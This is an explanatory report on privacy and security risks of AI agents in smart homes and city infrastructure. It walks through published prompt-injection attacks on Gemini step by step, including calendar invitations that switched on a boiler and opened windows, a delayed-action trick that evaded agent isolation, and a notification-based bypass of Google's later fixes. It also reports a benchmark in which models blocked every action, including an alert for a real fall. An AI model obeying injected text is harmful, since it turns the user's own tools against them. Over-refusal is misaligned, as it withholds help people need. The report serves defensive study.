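# Privacy and Security of AI Agents in Homes and Public Infrastructure

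## What are these agents, and what can they sense and control?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, as well as answering questions. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a calendar, searching camera footage or switching on a heater. In homes, agents have begun to replace older voice assistants, which matched each request to one of a fixed set of commands. In cities, agents are mostly still proposals for software that would read traffic cameras and street sensors and help run signals or utilities. Both settings combine a continuous record of what people do with control over physical equipment, so an attack can expose someone's private life, change the state of a building or street, or do both.

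### The parts of an agent, and what falls short of one

Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text that produces text in reply to text. On its own, an LLM remembers nothing between calls and cannot operate anything. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025), a survey of agent security, divides an agent into five components: the model, its memory, the design patterns that structure its reasoning, its tools, and its guardrails (the safety checks around it). Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, connects these components in a loop. It sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and the settings to use, the orchestrator runs the tool and passes back the result, and the loop repeats until the model requests no more tools.

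Short-term memory holds the current request and the results so far, while long-term memory keeps facts, rules and past events across sessions. Wibowo and Polyzos argue that every component that adds ability also adds to the attack surface, which is all the points at which an attacker can put something into a system, take data out of it or disrupt it. For example, long-term memory lets an assistant recall a preference a month later, but an attacker can also plant a false record there that still affects what the assistant does by then.

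An agent differs from other automation in what determines its next step. Wibowo and Polyzos write that a predefined workflow executes fixed steps, whereas in a true agent the LLM determines the course of action. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction in different terms. Its "traditional AI agents" perform specific tasks on set instructions, and only "agentic AI" plans and decides independently. Because the terms are so unsettled, a product's label is weak evidence of whether it is an agent, and it is more useful to ask whether a model picks the action.

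A fixed automation rule fails that test. In Google's home software, users build such rules from starters, conditions and actions. For example, a rule can start when the front door opens, check whether the sun has set, and if so switch on the hall light. The rule responds the same way every time, and no message can change its response. It can still break down, and Google tells users to treat automations only as a convenience because they can depend on a working internet connection and on services from Google and the device makers.

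A wake-word detector only detects whether someone has said a particular phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". A camera that only classifies objects attaches a label such as "person" or "vehicle" to part of a picture. Newer home cameras can also respond to questions about what they record. Google, for example, has added features that let a user ask whether the children left their bikes in the driveway and receive the relevant clips. Such a camera interprets what it records but takes no action. It becomes part of an agent once an agent can call it as a tool.

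These distinctions determine which evidence applies to which device. An attack that inserts text into an LLM's input has no effect on a thermostat that follows fixed rules, and a printed pattern that fools an object detector may not affect an LLM.

### Which systems qualify in late 2026

Amazon's Alexa+ probably has the widest potential reach of the home agents. *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026) reports that by October 2026 it was free to all Prime members on Echo speakers and displays, tablets, the app and the web. Most public information about how it works comes from Amazon. In February 2025 the company described an architecture that lets LLMs call APIs, the interfaces through which one program operates another, and string several calls together. Its example was a request to book a lunch table and text the plan to a friend. Amazon groups the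 systems, interfaces and instructions for each kind of task into "experts", which also control home devices.

On that description, Alexa+ is an agent. Amazon reserves "agentic" for the narrower ability to work through a website as a person would when a company offers no suitable API. The simplest requests involve a single choice. The German report *Amazon baut Alexa+ für Smarthome und Buchungen aus* (2026) covered a developer kit that lets Alexa+ match a plainly worded request to a device function. In Amazon's example, the user describes the clothes in a washing machine and the assistant selects the programme. A model still picks the action, but the agent has little opportunity to make a mistake.

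Google is replacing its older Assistant with Gemini for Home, which uses an LLM to control devices. The changeover has had problems. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026) reports a November update that should reduce unhelpful refusals and let the assistant ask which device the user meant when several match. The update also fixed rare cases in which sleep timers were not set.

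The clearest case of an agent in the home is an outside agent that the householder connects to their devices. On 16 September 2026 Google opened early access to Home MCP, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* that a connected agent can reach every device in a Google Home and the home's event history. Google blocks these agents from unlocking doors, and warns in its documentation that connecting one can cause "unexpected or even undesired behaviour". Few households can use Home MCP so far because Google limits it to US subscribers on a $20-a-month plan, who must also set up a cloud project and credentials.

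By November, Keverenge noted, these outside agents could also create and update household automations. An agent can thus write a fixed rule that keeps running after the conversation ends, without further review by a model.

There is much less evidence for city agents. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Intelligence Systems in Urban Space* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and offers a blueprint, a research agenda and a prototype. It describes current city operations as manual workflows and isolated systems, each drawing on narrow data. A product sold as "AI traffic management" may consist of an object detector and a timing formula, so the label does not establish that a model chooses any action.

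### One request in a shared flat

Suppose a tenant has set up a smart speaker, a flatmate has joined the same home in the app, and a friend is staying for the week. The tenant says the wake word and asks the assistant to warm the living room in time for tomorrow's dinner. The agent has to look up the dinner in a calendar and then set a thermostat.

**Microphone.** The speaker waits in standby while its wake-word detector listens. Google states that in this mode the assistant does not send speech to Google or anyone else. When the detector finds a match, the speaker sends the request to Google's servers, and data leaves the flat for the first time. A sound that resembles the wake word can also trigger this transmission. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reported changes in June that should make such accidents rarer. Amazon's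 *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* call them "false wakes". Amazon's *Alexa Smart Properties for Senior Living End User FAQs* explain that more powerful computers in the cloud check the audio again and end the stream if they do not find the wake word. By then, a snippet of speech has already left the home.

Some Echo owners could once have their commands processed on the device. *Do You Hear What I Hear?* (Jackson, 2025) reported that Amazon withdrew that setting on 28 March 2025. WashU, the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, said the technical reason was that speakers and phones lack the processing power to run large AI models.

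Software on a server turns the user's speech into text. Google saves transcripts of what users say and what the assistant replies. It saves the audio recordings only if the user has turned on a separate setting, so a household that has declined audio recording still leaves a written record.

The LLM receives the transcript and any context the service supplies. Google uses data to provide Gemini for Home, including the names of rooms, devices and household members, the status of each device, existing automations, the general location and any facts the user has asked it to remember. Amazon's system sends each request to the most suitable of several models, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude.

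**Tool call.** The model outputs a request for the calendar entry, and the orchestrator fetches it. Outside instructions can enter at this step, because a colleague, a restaurant's booking system or a stranger may have sent the tenant an invitation. The model receives both the tenant's request and the calendar entry as text, and it has no dependable way to treat the request as a command and the entry only as information. Wibowo and Polyzos define prompt injection as input that tricks a model into disregarding its original instructions, which can lead to stolen data or unauthorised use of tools. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are hidden in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Researchers have demonstrated this against Gemini with calendar invitations.

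Every linked account can add to the number of people whose information reaches an agent. Under its *Alexa Terms of Use*, Amazon uses the cloud to process information from linked services such as email, and Alexa+ can also open websites. People can also reach an agent by speaking. For some requests, Google's assistant keeps the microphone active after it answers, so anyone in the room can follow up without a wake word.

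**Device.** If the calendar entry is harmless, the model makes a second call, to the thermostat. If the thermostat is from another manufacturer, the command may pass through that company's servers, giving one more organisation a record of it. The thermostat switches on the heating and reports its new state.

According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, the company keeps this activity for 18 months by default and uses it to develop its services, including training generative AI models. Users can choose 3 or 36 months instead, disable automatic deletion, or turn the history off. With the history off, Google still saves activity for up to 24 hours.

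The friend in the spare room may never have seen any of these settings. The friend is a bystander, someone a system senses who neither owns it nor agreed to its use. Google does not train its models on requests from guests it cannot identify, but it temporarily stores the transcripts to deal with technical problems. It leaves the account holder to explain the arrangement to everyone else in the home, including children and visitors.

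### A camera above a city junction

A simple traffic application can use a camera above a four-way junction without involving an agent. An object detector marks each car, bus, cyclist and pedestrian in every frame, and a tracking program links the marks over time. Dong and colleagues describe the general method, in which the tracker matches points, image patches or learned features from one frame to the next, then smooths over noisy or missing matches to obtain a consistent trajectory. The application uses only totals, such as eleven cars waiting on the northern approach, and a formula converts these into longer or shorter green phases. The controller that switches the lights is operational technology (OT), which means computers that run physical processes.

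The data that leaves the junction depends on where the detector runs. If it runs in a roadside cabinet (edge processing), the images can stay there and only the counts need to be sent on. If the city streams video to a central server, it sends faces and number plates too. How long the city stores the data matters as much as where it processes it. The tracker needs a car's trajectory for a few seconds to avoid counting the car twice, but a city that keeps the trajectories has a record of individual movements that it didn't need for timing the lights.

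To hijack a system that consists of a detector and a formula, an attacker would have to deceive the camera, falsify the counts in transit or break into the server. If the city adds an LLM agent of the kind that Dong and colleagues envisage, an attacker could also hijack the system with a sentence. Their design starts from a "twin", a computable model of the city that is kept up to date with new observations. In an inner loop, the agent grounds its understanding in the twin, reasons and verifies its conclusions. An outer loop links the city's data, the twin and the agent's actions, and feeds the observed results back into the twin.

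Such an agent might also read roadworks notices and residents' complaints. It could treat any text in those sources, or on a placard in the camera's view, as an instruction. A false observation might remain in the digital twin and distort later decisions, much as a planted memory would in a home assistant.

Almost everyone at the junction is a bystander. Bystanders have no account where they can review or delete logs, and no wake word marks when data collection begins.

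### What the data can disclose

| Data | Typical sources | Possible inferences |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Smart speakers, doorbells | Who is speaking, their plans, signs of illness |
| Video | Home cameras, junction cameras | Visitors, companions, vehicles, daily habits |
| Floor plans | Robot vacuum cleaners, room names in apps | Size and layout of the home, use of each room |
| Presence | Motion sensors, radar, phones | When people sleep and when the home is empty |
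| Energy use | Thermostats, appliances, smart meters | Working hours, holidays, number of occupants |
| Movement | Phones, vehicle trackers, number-plate readers | Commutes, regular visits to a clinic or place of worship |

Manufacturers already sell some of these inferences as features. According to Google, when a Nest thermostat senses someone in a room after a long period without activity, it can adjust the temperature on the assumption that the person has just woken up or come home. One of Google's displays uses low-power radar to track a sleeper's movement and breathing without a camera. It also detects coughing and snoring, keeping the audio on the device and sending Google only a record that the sounds occurred. The display may attribute a partner's snoring to the account holder.

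A sensor may also have a use that isn't obvious from its name. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* explains that cutting the power to an Echo's microphones also disables presence detection on the models that support it.

Agents make such records far easier to use. Constantin reports that early testers of Home MCP built agents that summarise footage from several cameras, and that a parent can ask what the children did when they got home and receive the clips. An agent can also use device history to count the loads of laundry done in a week. Previously, someone would have had to watch the footage or compile the history, and the work involved gave the household some protection. Whether an answer violates anyone's privacy depends on who receives it. Under the theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information should fit the norms of the setting it came from. A parent's question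 about the children may fit those norms, but a landlord's would not.

### Who might misuse them, and what harm follows

A threat model states who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and which parts of the system the defender trusts. A *remote sender* may need only an email address to send an invitation to. In a city, a remote attacker might submit a false incident report or probe a traffic server from another country. *Someone nearby* can talk through an open window or hold a sign up to a camera. Google warns that guests may be able to activate a speaker, adjust the thermostat or view video on a display.

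*Household members* are harder to defend against because they already have access. Google advises users to invite only people they trust, since members of a home receive broad rights. Members enrolled in Voice Match, which recognises individual voices, can use a smart display to search the video history of compatible cameras, if the subscription includes that feature. A controlling partner could use this access to monitor the household.

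An *insider* works for the manufacturer, one of its contractors or the city. Google's human reviewers, some of whom work for outside providers, may read and annotate interactions with Gemini for Home. Google withholds video, audio and personally identifiable information from them unless the user separately consents.

The *operator*, meaning the company or public authority that runs the system, can change the terms for all users at once, as Amazon did when it ended local processing. Its rules may also differ between products that look alike to the user. For example, Google does not use interactions with Gemini for Home to show ads, but it may use the text of spoken requests to the older Assistant to do so. A *state* can order an operator to hand over its logs or have its own intelligence services break into the system. If the operator keeps logs for only a short time, such an order can obtain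 less data.

Security engineers classify the resulting harm by which of three properties it violates. The first, confidentiality, means that only authorised people can read the data. A stranger who watches a bedroom camera breaches it, and so does a city employee who looks up a former partner's car in the junction's records. The second, integrity, means that data and commands stay correct and that only authorised people can change them. Hidden text in an invitation that makes a home assistant switch on a heater violates integrity, as do false vehicle counts that keep a city's traffic lights green for an empty road.

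Availability means that a system works when people need it. Even without an attacker, an outage at a device maker can stop the heating on a cold night. At the junction, an attacker could flood the network until the camera feed fails and the signals fall back on fixed timings. Protecting one of these properties can also weaken another. Google's block on unlocking doors protects the lock's integrity from a hijacked agent, but it removes a useful function for a resident who cannot easily reach the door.

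## How can an email or a calendar invitation hijack a home assistant?

An attacker can hijack a home assistant by sending its user an email or a calendar invitation with instructions for the assistant in the title. The assistant follows them when the user later asks what is coming up. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated it against Google's Gemini, using invitations to switch on a boiler, open windows and turn on lights.

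The researchers, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, tested Gemini on the web, Gemini on a phone and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. Ordinary customers used these same products, but the researchers ran every experiment on their own accounts. They call the technique "promptware", meaning a prompt written to behave like malicious software. The attacker needs a laptop and the victim's email address, but no expertise in attacking AI models and no access to Google's systems.

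### From the calendar to the boiler

The invitation first has to reach the victim's calendar. Google Calendar lets users choose whether to show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they have responded by email. Under the most open setting, a stranger's invitation appears without any action by the user. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default, but did not measure this. Limiting invitations to known senders does little against a colleague, a spouse or a former friend, all of whom the researchers consider plausible attackers.

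The invitation does nothing until the user asks about upcoming events. Gemini then fetches the calendar entries and adds them to its context, the text the model works from. If the model treats the title as an instruction, it can use any tools the user has connected, with the user's permissions. The attacker doesn't need a password or a flaw in the boiler, because the command comes from the user's assistant.

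Google had anticipated part of this. Gemini's orchestrator, itself an LLM, plans the work and hands it to specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone functions. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent kept its context private and returned only its output, so the calendar agent could not call the home agent directly when it read a malicious title.

The safeguards limited what could follow within one request, so the researchers delayed the action until the next one. The calendar agent's output included the title, so the instruction still entered the orchestrator's context. The instruction was for Gemini to wait until the user made an ordinary reply, such as thanking it. That reply started a new round of planning in which the orchestrator was allowed to call the home agent, with the malicious text still in the conversation. Security researcher Johann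 Rehberger had published this technique, known as delayed tool invocation, before the study.

### What the 14 scenarios showed

Nassi and colleagues sort their 14 scenarios into five threat classes by what the attacker gains control of. In *short-term context poisoning*, the attacker controls what the assistant says during one session. In the demonstrations, the assistant read abuse aloud and promoted an investment. In *long-term memory poisoning*, the attacker plants a false entry that affects later sessions too. In *tool misuse*, the attacker makes the agent that read the malicious text act against the user, for example by deleting a calendar event.

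The attacks with physical effects used *automatic agent invocation*, in which text read by one agent triggers another. The researchers used the phone application to open the windows and operate the boiler and lights. A user could easily reverse each action, but only after noticing it. The researchers point out that someone who is away might not discover a running boiler for hours or days, and that a burglar could use an open window.

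*Automatic app invocation*, which extends the attack to other apps on an Android phone, produced the worst privacy breaches. Gemini opened the Zoom video-calling app and streamed the user's camera into the attacker's meeting. It also opened a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location through the phone's internet address, and sent the titles of six meetings to a server outside the user's control.

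The evidence is stronger for some of the 14 scenarios than for others. The paper infers the phishing scenario from the spam demonstration and the self-spreading worm from the email demonstration. The evidence for disinformation through long-term memory comes from earlier work by Rehberger. The email demonstration, labeled "exfiltration of a user's emails", leaked only the subject line of a message. The paper also does not report how many attempts failed. An LLM can respond differently to the same text each time, so one recorded success shows that an attack is possible but not how often it works.

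### How the researchers rated the risk

To compare such different harms, Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cybersecurity risks in cars. They first rate each threat's financial, operational, safety and privacy impact as negligible, minor, moderate, severe or critical. The highest of the four ratings becomes the threat's overall impact.

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. An average of at least 2.4 counts as "very likely", 1.8 to 2.4 as "likely", 1.2 to 1.8 as "moderately likely", 0.6 to 1.2 as "unlikely", and anything lower as "very unlikely". A grid then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

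For the boiler, the researchers scored privacy as negligible, financial and operational impact as minor, and safety as moderate, which makes the overall impact moderate. The table shows the likelihood calculation for the attack as they carried it out, then for their estimate of what defeating their proposed defences would take.

| Factor | As demonstrated | With proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (laptop) | 1 (cluster of specialised processors) |
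| Expertise | 2 (computing graduate) | 1 (doctoral-level AI skills) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge needed | 2 (email address) | 0 (inner workings of the defences) |
| Preparation time | 3 (under a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
| **Average** | **15 ÷ 6 = 2.5** | **7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17** |
| **Likelihood** | **Very likely** | **Unlikely** |
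| **Risk at moderate impact** | **High** | **Low** |

The boiler's High rating depends much more on its safety score than on any single likelihood score. The researchers' scale gives an unwanted boiler activation as an example of moderate safety impact, and if they had called it minor, the risk would have been Medium. The six likelihood factors would have to lose five points between them to lower the rating to Medium.

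Opening the windows scored higher because the method uses the worst of the four impact ratings. The researchers rated the safety impact as severe, since a burglar might climb in, and the privacy impact as critical, since someone might photograph the resident. The privacy rating makes the overall risk Critical, although that harm also requires someone to be outside with a camera.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats High to Critical, but their text lists only ten of the 14 at those levels, or 71%. The published figure fits 11 out of 15, which would be the count if the Zoom attack appears twice, once by invitation and once by email. All the threats except phishing have the same likelihood score, so their ratings differ almost entirely because of impact. "Very likely" here means that the attack is easy to mount, and is not a measured success rate or an estimate of how many households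 will suffer it.

### Google's fixes, and an attack that got past them

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In a statement for the paper that June, Google described three main changes. Gemini would ask for explicit approval before potentially risky operations, including device control and actions that cross from one application to another. It would also check links more strictly and filter incoming content with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise malicious instructions. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held, but it gave no success rates in the statement.

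Nassi and colleagues separately estimated how much risk would remain if an assistant used five defences they chose. These would isolate the agents from one another, limit chains of tool calls, screen inputs and outputs with fixed rules, require confirmation when outside data is involved, and compare what the assistant would do with and without that data. The researchers concluded that the risk from every threat would fall to between Very Low and Medium, with the windows at Medium and the boiler at Low.

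That estimate deserves caution. The researchers judged what an attacker would need and put the new scores through the same formula, but they did not build the combined system and attack it. Two of their defences, isolation and limits on chaining, closely resemble restrictions that Gemini already had and that the delayed action evaded. Google deployed a different set of fixes, so the lower ratings do not measure their effect.

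Or Yair, who co-wrote the study, ran a better test of those fixes. In SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), Yair reports that the updated Gemini voice assistant on Android refused the old delayed instruction every time. Yair then got past the fixes by using message notifications, which Gemini can read aloud. Any app that lets a stranger send a message, such as WhatsApp or SMS, could deliver the malicious text. The new technique made the assistant's safety check record the user's consent to an action the user did not know about.

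With it, Yair regained control of windows, a boiler and lights, and could again start a Zoom stream. The attack also had two lasting effects that the earlier study had failed to achieve. According to The Hacker News (2026), Gemini saved a false name for the user in its long-term memory and accepted a recurring task to read the user's recent messages every evening. SafeBreach warns that, because this memory belongs to the account, a notification on a phone could affect what the same user's smart speaker does later, though Yair did not demonstrate this.

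SafeBreach reported the attack on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement. Yair found the gap by trial and error, whereas the residual rating assumed months of preparation and doctoral expertise. The rating concerned other defences, so this does not refute it, but it is a reason to distrust untested estimates of attacker effort. The attack also shows that spoken confirmation protects users only if they understand the question.

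Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its classifiers had stopped the new attack. The fix runs on Google's servers, so users had nothing to install. Jungco (2026) adds in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* that users can block this route entirely by revoking Gemini's access to notifications, but Gemini can then no longer read their messages aloud. Google does not present such fixes as final. Its security engineer Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem is not one "you 'solve' and move on".

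Neither study tested a Gemini for Home speaker or Alexa+, and no comparable public test of either product appears to exist, so their resistance to the attack is unknown. The attack requires text from outsiders to reach a model that can also operate the home, and these conditions are not unique to one company. A householder can create them by connecting a third-party agent to both an inbox and Google's Home MCP. Google's block on unlocking doors would then limit the damage, but an attacker could still control the heating.

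### The attack among its successors

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which Nassi co-wrote, places the calendar attack in a longer history. Security engineers use a kill chain to break an attack into stages, each of which gives the defender a chance to interrupt it. The paper divides promptware attacks into seven stages and applies them to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

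| Stage | What happens | In the calendar attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | The assistant reads the invitation |
| Privilege escalation | The model goes beyond a limit on its behaviour | The delayed action evades the safeguards |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model explore what it can reach | Absent |
| Persistence | The text survives beyond one exchange | The invitation stays in the calendar |
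| Command and control | The attacker sends fresh instructions later | Absent |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, apps or people | Gemini opens other apps on the phone |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Device control and covert video |

Brodt and colleagues therefore count five stages for the calendar attack, the most of any case in their collection. The attack persists only weakly, because the invitation takes effect again only when a request brings it back into the conversation. Text in an assistant's long-term memory, by contrast, can influence every later conversation, whatever the user asks. That makes the false name Yair planted through a notification more persistent than the invitation, although the name itself was harmless.

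Later attacks extended the calendar attack's abilities or added new ones. In GeminiJack, disclosed in December 2025, an attacker could leak company data from Google's Gemini Enterprise by sharing a document or an invitation, without the victim clicking anything. ZombieAgent, a January 2026 attack on ChatGPT, combined long-term memory with the ability to copy itself to new victims. Reprompt, from the same month, let an attacker keep sending new instructions to a hijacked Microsoft Copilot session. All three targeted data. The calendar attack is the only one of the 36 cases for which control of household devices is listed as an outcome.

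In the paper's yearly breakdown, none of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 from 2025 onwards. Brodt and colleagues read this as an evolution from simple tricks into multistep malware. This is plausible, but they chose prominent cases, and researchers have an incentive to publish more elaborate attacks each year. The number of stages is also a poor guide to harm, since a short attack that opens a window may matter more to a household than a long one that leaks a meeting title.

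The framework is more useful for showing which stages of an attack have few defences. Brodt and colleagues found many proposals for keeping malicious text out or training models to refuse it, but only three against lateral movement and none against reconnaissance. A household assistant that lets malicious text in could still do little damage if it cannot pass a command from the calendar to the heating.

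### Has anyone used this outside research?

There is no public evidence that anyone has used an invitation or a notification to take over a stranger's home. Jungco reports that researchers found no real-world exploitation of the notification attack. However, hidden instructions aimed at AI systems are already on the open web, and two large scans suggest their purpose.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched a main sample of 1.2 billion web addresses and two catalogues of internet-connected servers. They confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages. Roughly eight pages per million in the main sample were affected. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of a page that a browser does not display. Site operators themselves had placed most of those in the main sample. Common aims across the whole collection included keeping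 AI systems away from the operators' content, detecting bots and improving a reputation. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed attacks with unfamiliar wording.

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 trials to test whether 13 models would follow such instructions while summarising a page. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish the parts of a document. These rates are for mostly crude instructions on web pages, so they cannot replace the missing success rate for targeted invitations.

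Google scanned archived web pages too, and had to discard many false alarms from articles that only discussed prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that the real injections included pranks, attempts to turn AI agents away or influence search results, and some malicious attacks. A few tried to make an AI system send out private data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as finding few advanced attacks and concluding that attackers "have yet not productionized this research at scale".

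Both scans examined public material, so neither could have found malicious calendar invitations, emails or notifications, which sit in private accounts. The companies that run those accounts are in the best position to look for them. A victim might not recognise an attack, because a boiler turned on by an attacker looks much like one with a faulty timer.

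## Can signs, screens and overheard speech command an agent?

Signs, screens and overheard speech can command an agent. An agent with a camera and a microphone receives a television advert, a note on the fridge and a resident's request through the same sensors, and it may act on any of them. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ambient multimodal prompt injection" for cases where an agent mistakes speech, text or images in its surroundings for a command from its user. Unlike an injection through a malicious calendar invitation, an ambient injection may involve no attacker.

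The problem is older than language-model agents. In February 2017, a Super Bowl advert for Google Home set off the speakers in some viewers' homes, and Reisinger (2017) noted that adverts and broadcasts had triggered Amazon's Echo before. An article in the AI Incident Database reports that Google was working on making its speakers ignore adverts, and that owners could switch off the microphone in the meantime. Those speakers relied on wake-word detectors. A multimodal model, which takes in pictures or sound as well as text, could in principle tell an advert from a resident.

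### Who is speaking, to whom, and with what authority?

Before an agent acts on speech, it has to work out who spoke, whether the words were meant for it, and whether that person is allowed to give the command. A wake word is weak evidence on all three, and assistants that keep listening after they answer don't require one for follow-up speech.

Device-directed speech detection is the task of recognising speech meant for an assistant. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) cites earlier detectors with equal error rates of 5.2% and 6.5%. An equal error rate of 5.2% means that, when a detector is set so that its two error rates match, it wrongly accepts 5.2% of background speech and wrongly rejects 5.2% of genuine requests. At that setting, a detector that heard 200 stray remarks in a day would mistake about ten of them for requests.

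Some language models can reliably tell whether speech is meant for them when the wording is clear. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested three models on 880 unambiguous turns of conversation, 640 of them meant for another person. Two models classified about 99% of the turns correctly. The third answered every turn meant for it, but also answered 61.9% of those meant for someone else, often when the speaker had used that person's name.

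Better microphones only partly help an agent work out who is speaking to whom. In *BEARING* (2026), the direction of a sound helped far more to identify the speaker than the person addressed. Gaze and head position are stronger cues to the addressee, but an agent needs a camera to use them.

Someone who speaks directly to an assistant may still lack the authority to give it a particular command. For example, a guest may have no right to change the alarm settings. An attacker can also hide instructions in sound that seems harmless to people in the room, a technique that *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) calls auditory prompt injection.

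### What PromptShield-Home tested

Zhang and colleagues built a small benchmark, PromptShield-Home, to test these judgements in domestic scenes. Two researchers acted out scripted scenarios in a home with a smart speaker, smart lights, cameras and a television. Of the 19 scenarios, 17 are video clips, and the main results come from these. The other two are still images that only test whether a model can tell if a room is occupied.

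Each clip comes with a proposed action, such as turning off a light or sending an emergency alert. The system must execute the action, block it or ask the user. The benchmark therefore tests how a system decides whether to authorise an action, but not the planning and tool use of a full agent.

In seven clips, someone speaks but not to the agent. Another three contain a command-like message from a television or other screen. Four more concern health alerts. One of these shows a real fall, and the others include look-alikes such as a yoga pose. One clip shows occupants with conflicting wishes, and the last two contain genuine commands. The correct response is to act in three of the 17 clips.

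The researchers compared three layers of technology:

- **Traditional detectors** respond to a wake word, a body pose or a phrase on a screen.
- **A single multimodal model** judges the scene from video alone, from video with a speech transcript, or from video and sound together.
- **Several model calls combined** decide by majority vote, by specialist roles (addressee, safety and authorisation), or by arbitration, in which another model judges between two earlier decisions.

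Two rates measure the opposite ways of failing:

Unsafe-execution rate = no-action clips in which the system acted ÷ all 14 no-action clips

Safe-completion rate = action-required clips in which the system acted ÷ all 3 action-required clips

A good system has a low unsafe-execution rate and a high safe-completion rate. Asking the user counts as not acting in both formulas. The table shows counts rather than rates because one clip changes the safe-completion rate by 33 percentage points.

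| System | Acted when it should not | Acted when it should | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that always acts | 14 of 14 | 3 of 3 | 17.6% |
| Rule that never acts | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 | 82.4% |
| Traditional detectors | 14 of 14 | 3 of 3 | 17.6% |
| Video only | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 | 76.5% |
| Video, scene description | 1 of 14 | 0 of 3 | 70.6% |
| Video, speech transcript | 4 of 14 | 0 of 3 | 58.8% |
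| Video and sound | 1 of 14 | 0 of 3 | 5.9% |
| Video and sound, scene description | 1 of 14 | 0 of 3 | 17.6% |
| Video and sound, transcript | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 | 5.9% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 14 | 0 of 3 | 70.6% |
| Specialist roles | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 | 82.4% |
| Arbitration | 1 of 14 | 1 of 3 | 64.7% |

The detectors acted every time, but eight of the nine model configurations completed none of the three necessary actions. The ninth, arbitration, completed one, although Zhang and colleagues write in their summary of the results that every model scored zero. None of the nine sent the alert for the real fall, so the action arbitration completed must have been one of the two genuine commands.

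Giving the video model more information did not reliably help. It acted wrongly in four clips when it received speech transcripts, which were noisy. With more video frames, it still missed the fall, and with 64 or more it began to act wrongly in one of the injection clips.

The model that received both video and sound mostly asked the user. When the researchers repeated one of its configurations five times, it changed its decision on 16 of the 17 clips. They concluded that the model was unstable rather than cautious.

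### How a system that never acts scores 82%

The specialist configuration had the highest accuracy of any tested system, at 82.4%, but it blocked all 17 proposed actions. Blocking was correct in 14 of the 17 clips, so a rule that ignored the video and never acted would get the same score. In the other three clips, the system refused both genuine commands and failed to send for help for a person on the floor.

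Accuracy can even rank a system that does nothing above a more useful one. A system that completed all three necessary actions but acted wrongly in four other clips would be right in 13 of 17, or 76.5%, while the system that does nothing would be right in 14. The imbalance would be greater in an ordinary home, where a microphone picks up far more conversation than commands. If one remark in 100 were a command, a system that never acted would be 99% accurate.

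The two rates avoid this problem, but they don't reflect how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability that a situation calls for an action, *W* the harm from acting wrongly and *M* the harm from failing to act. Acting has the lower expected harm when (1 − *p*) × *W* is less than *p* × *M*, or when *p* is greater than *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*). If missing a fall is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should send the alert at any probability above 5%. If unlocking the door for a stranger is 19 times as bad as making a resident repeat the request, it should unlock only above 95%. The agent could also ask first, which works well for the door, but a person who has fallen may be unable to answer.

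An agent needs a different level of caution for each action. The models in PromptShield-Home were too cautious about the fall, but the same caution would be reasonable for a door lock.

### What the benchmark cannot establish

The sample is so small that a model that completed half of all genuine requests would fail three in a row one time in eight. The researchers also ran most configurations only once. Their largest model needs about 60 GB of graphics memory, which is too much for a model that runs continuously in a home.

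The result for the detectors is even weaker, because Zhang and colleagues did not run any. They noted what a conventional detector would do with each clip. Every clip contained a cue that could trigger one, so the 14 wrong actions out of 14 follow from the choice of clips. A real fall detector would sometimes miss a fall and would ignore some yoga poses.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the detectors and the video model were right about entirely different clips. The detectors were right about the three that needed action, and the model was right about 13 of the others. An ideal selector that always picked the correct one would score 16 out of 17, or 94.1%. Nobody has built that selector, and the researchers present the figure as an upper limit. It is also weak evidence that the two technologies complement each other, because an ideal selector between a rule that always acts and a rule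 that never acts would score 17 out of 17, even though neither rule uses the video.

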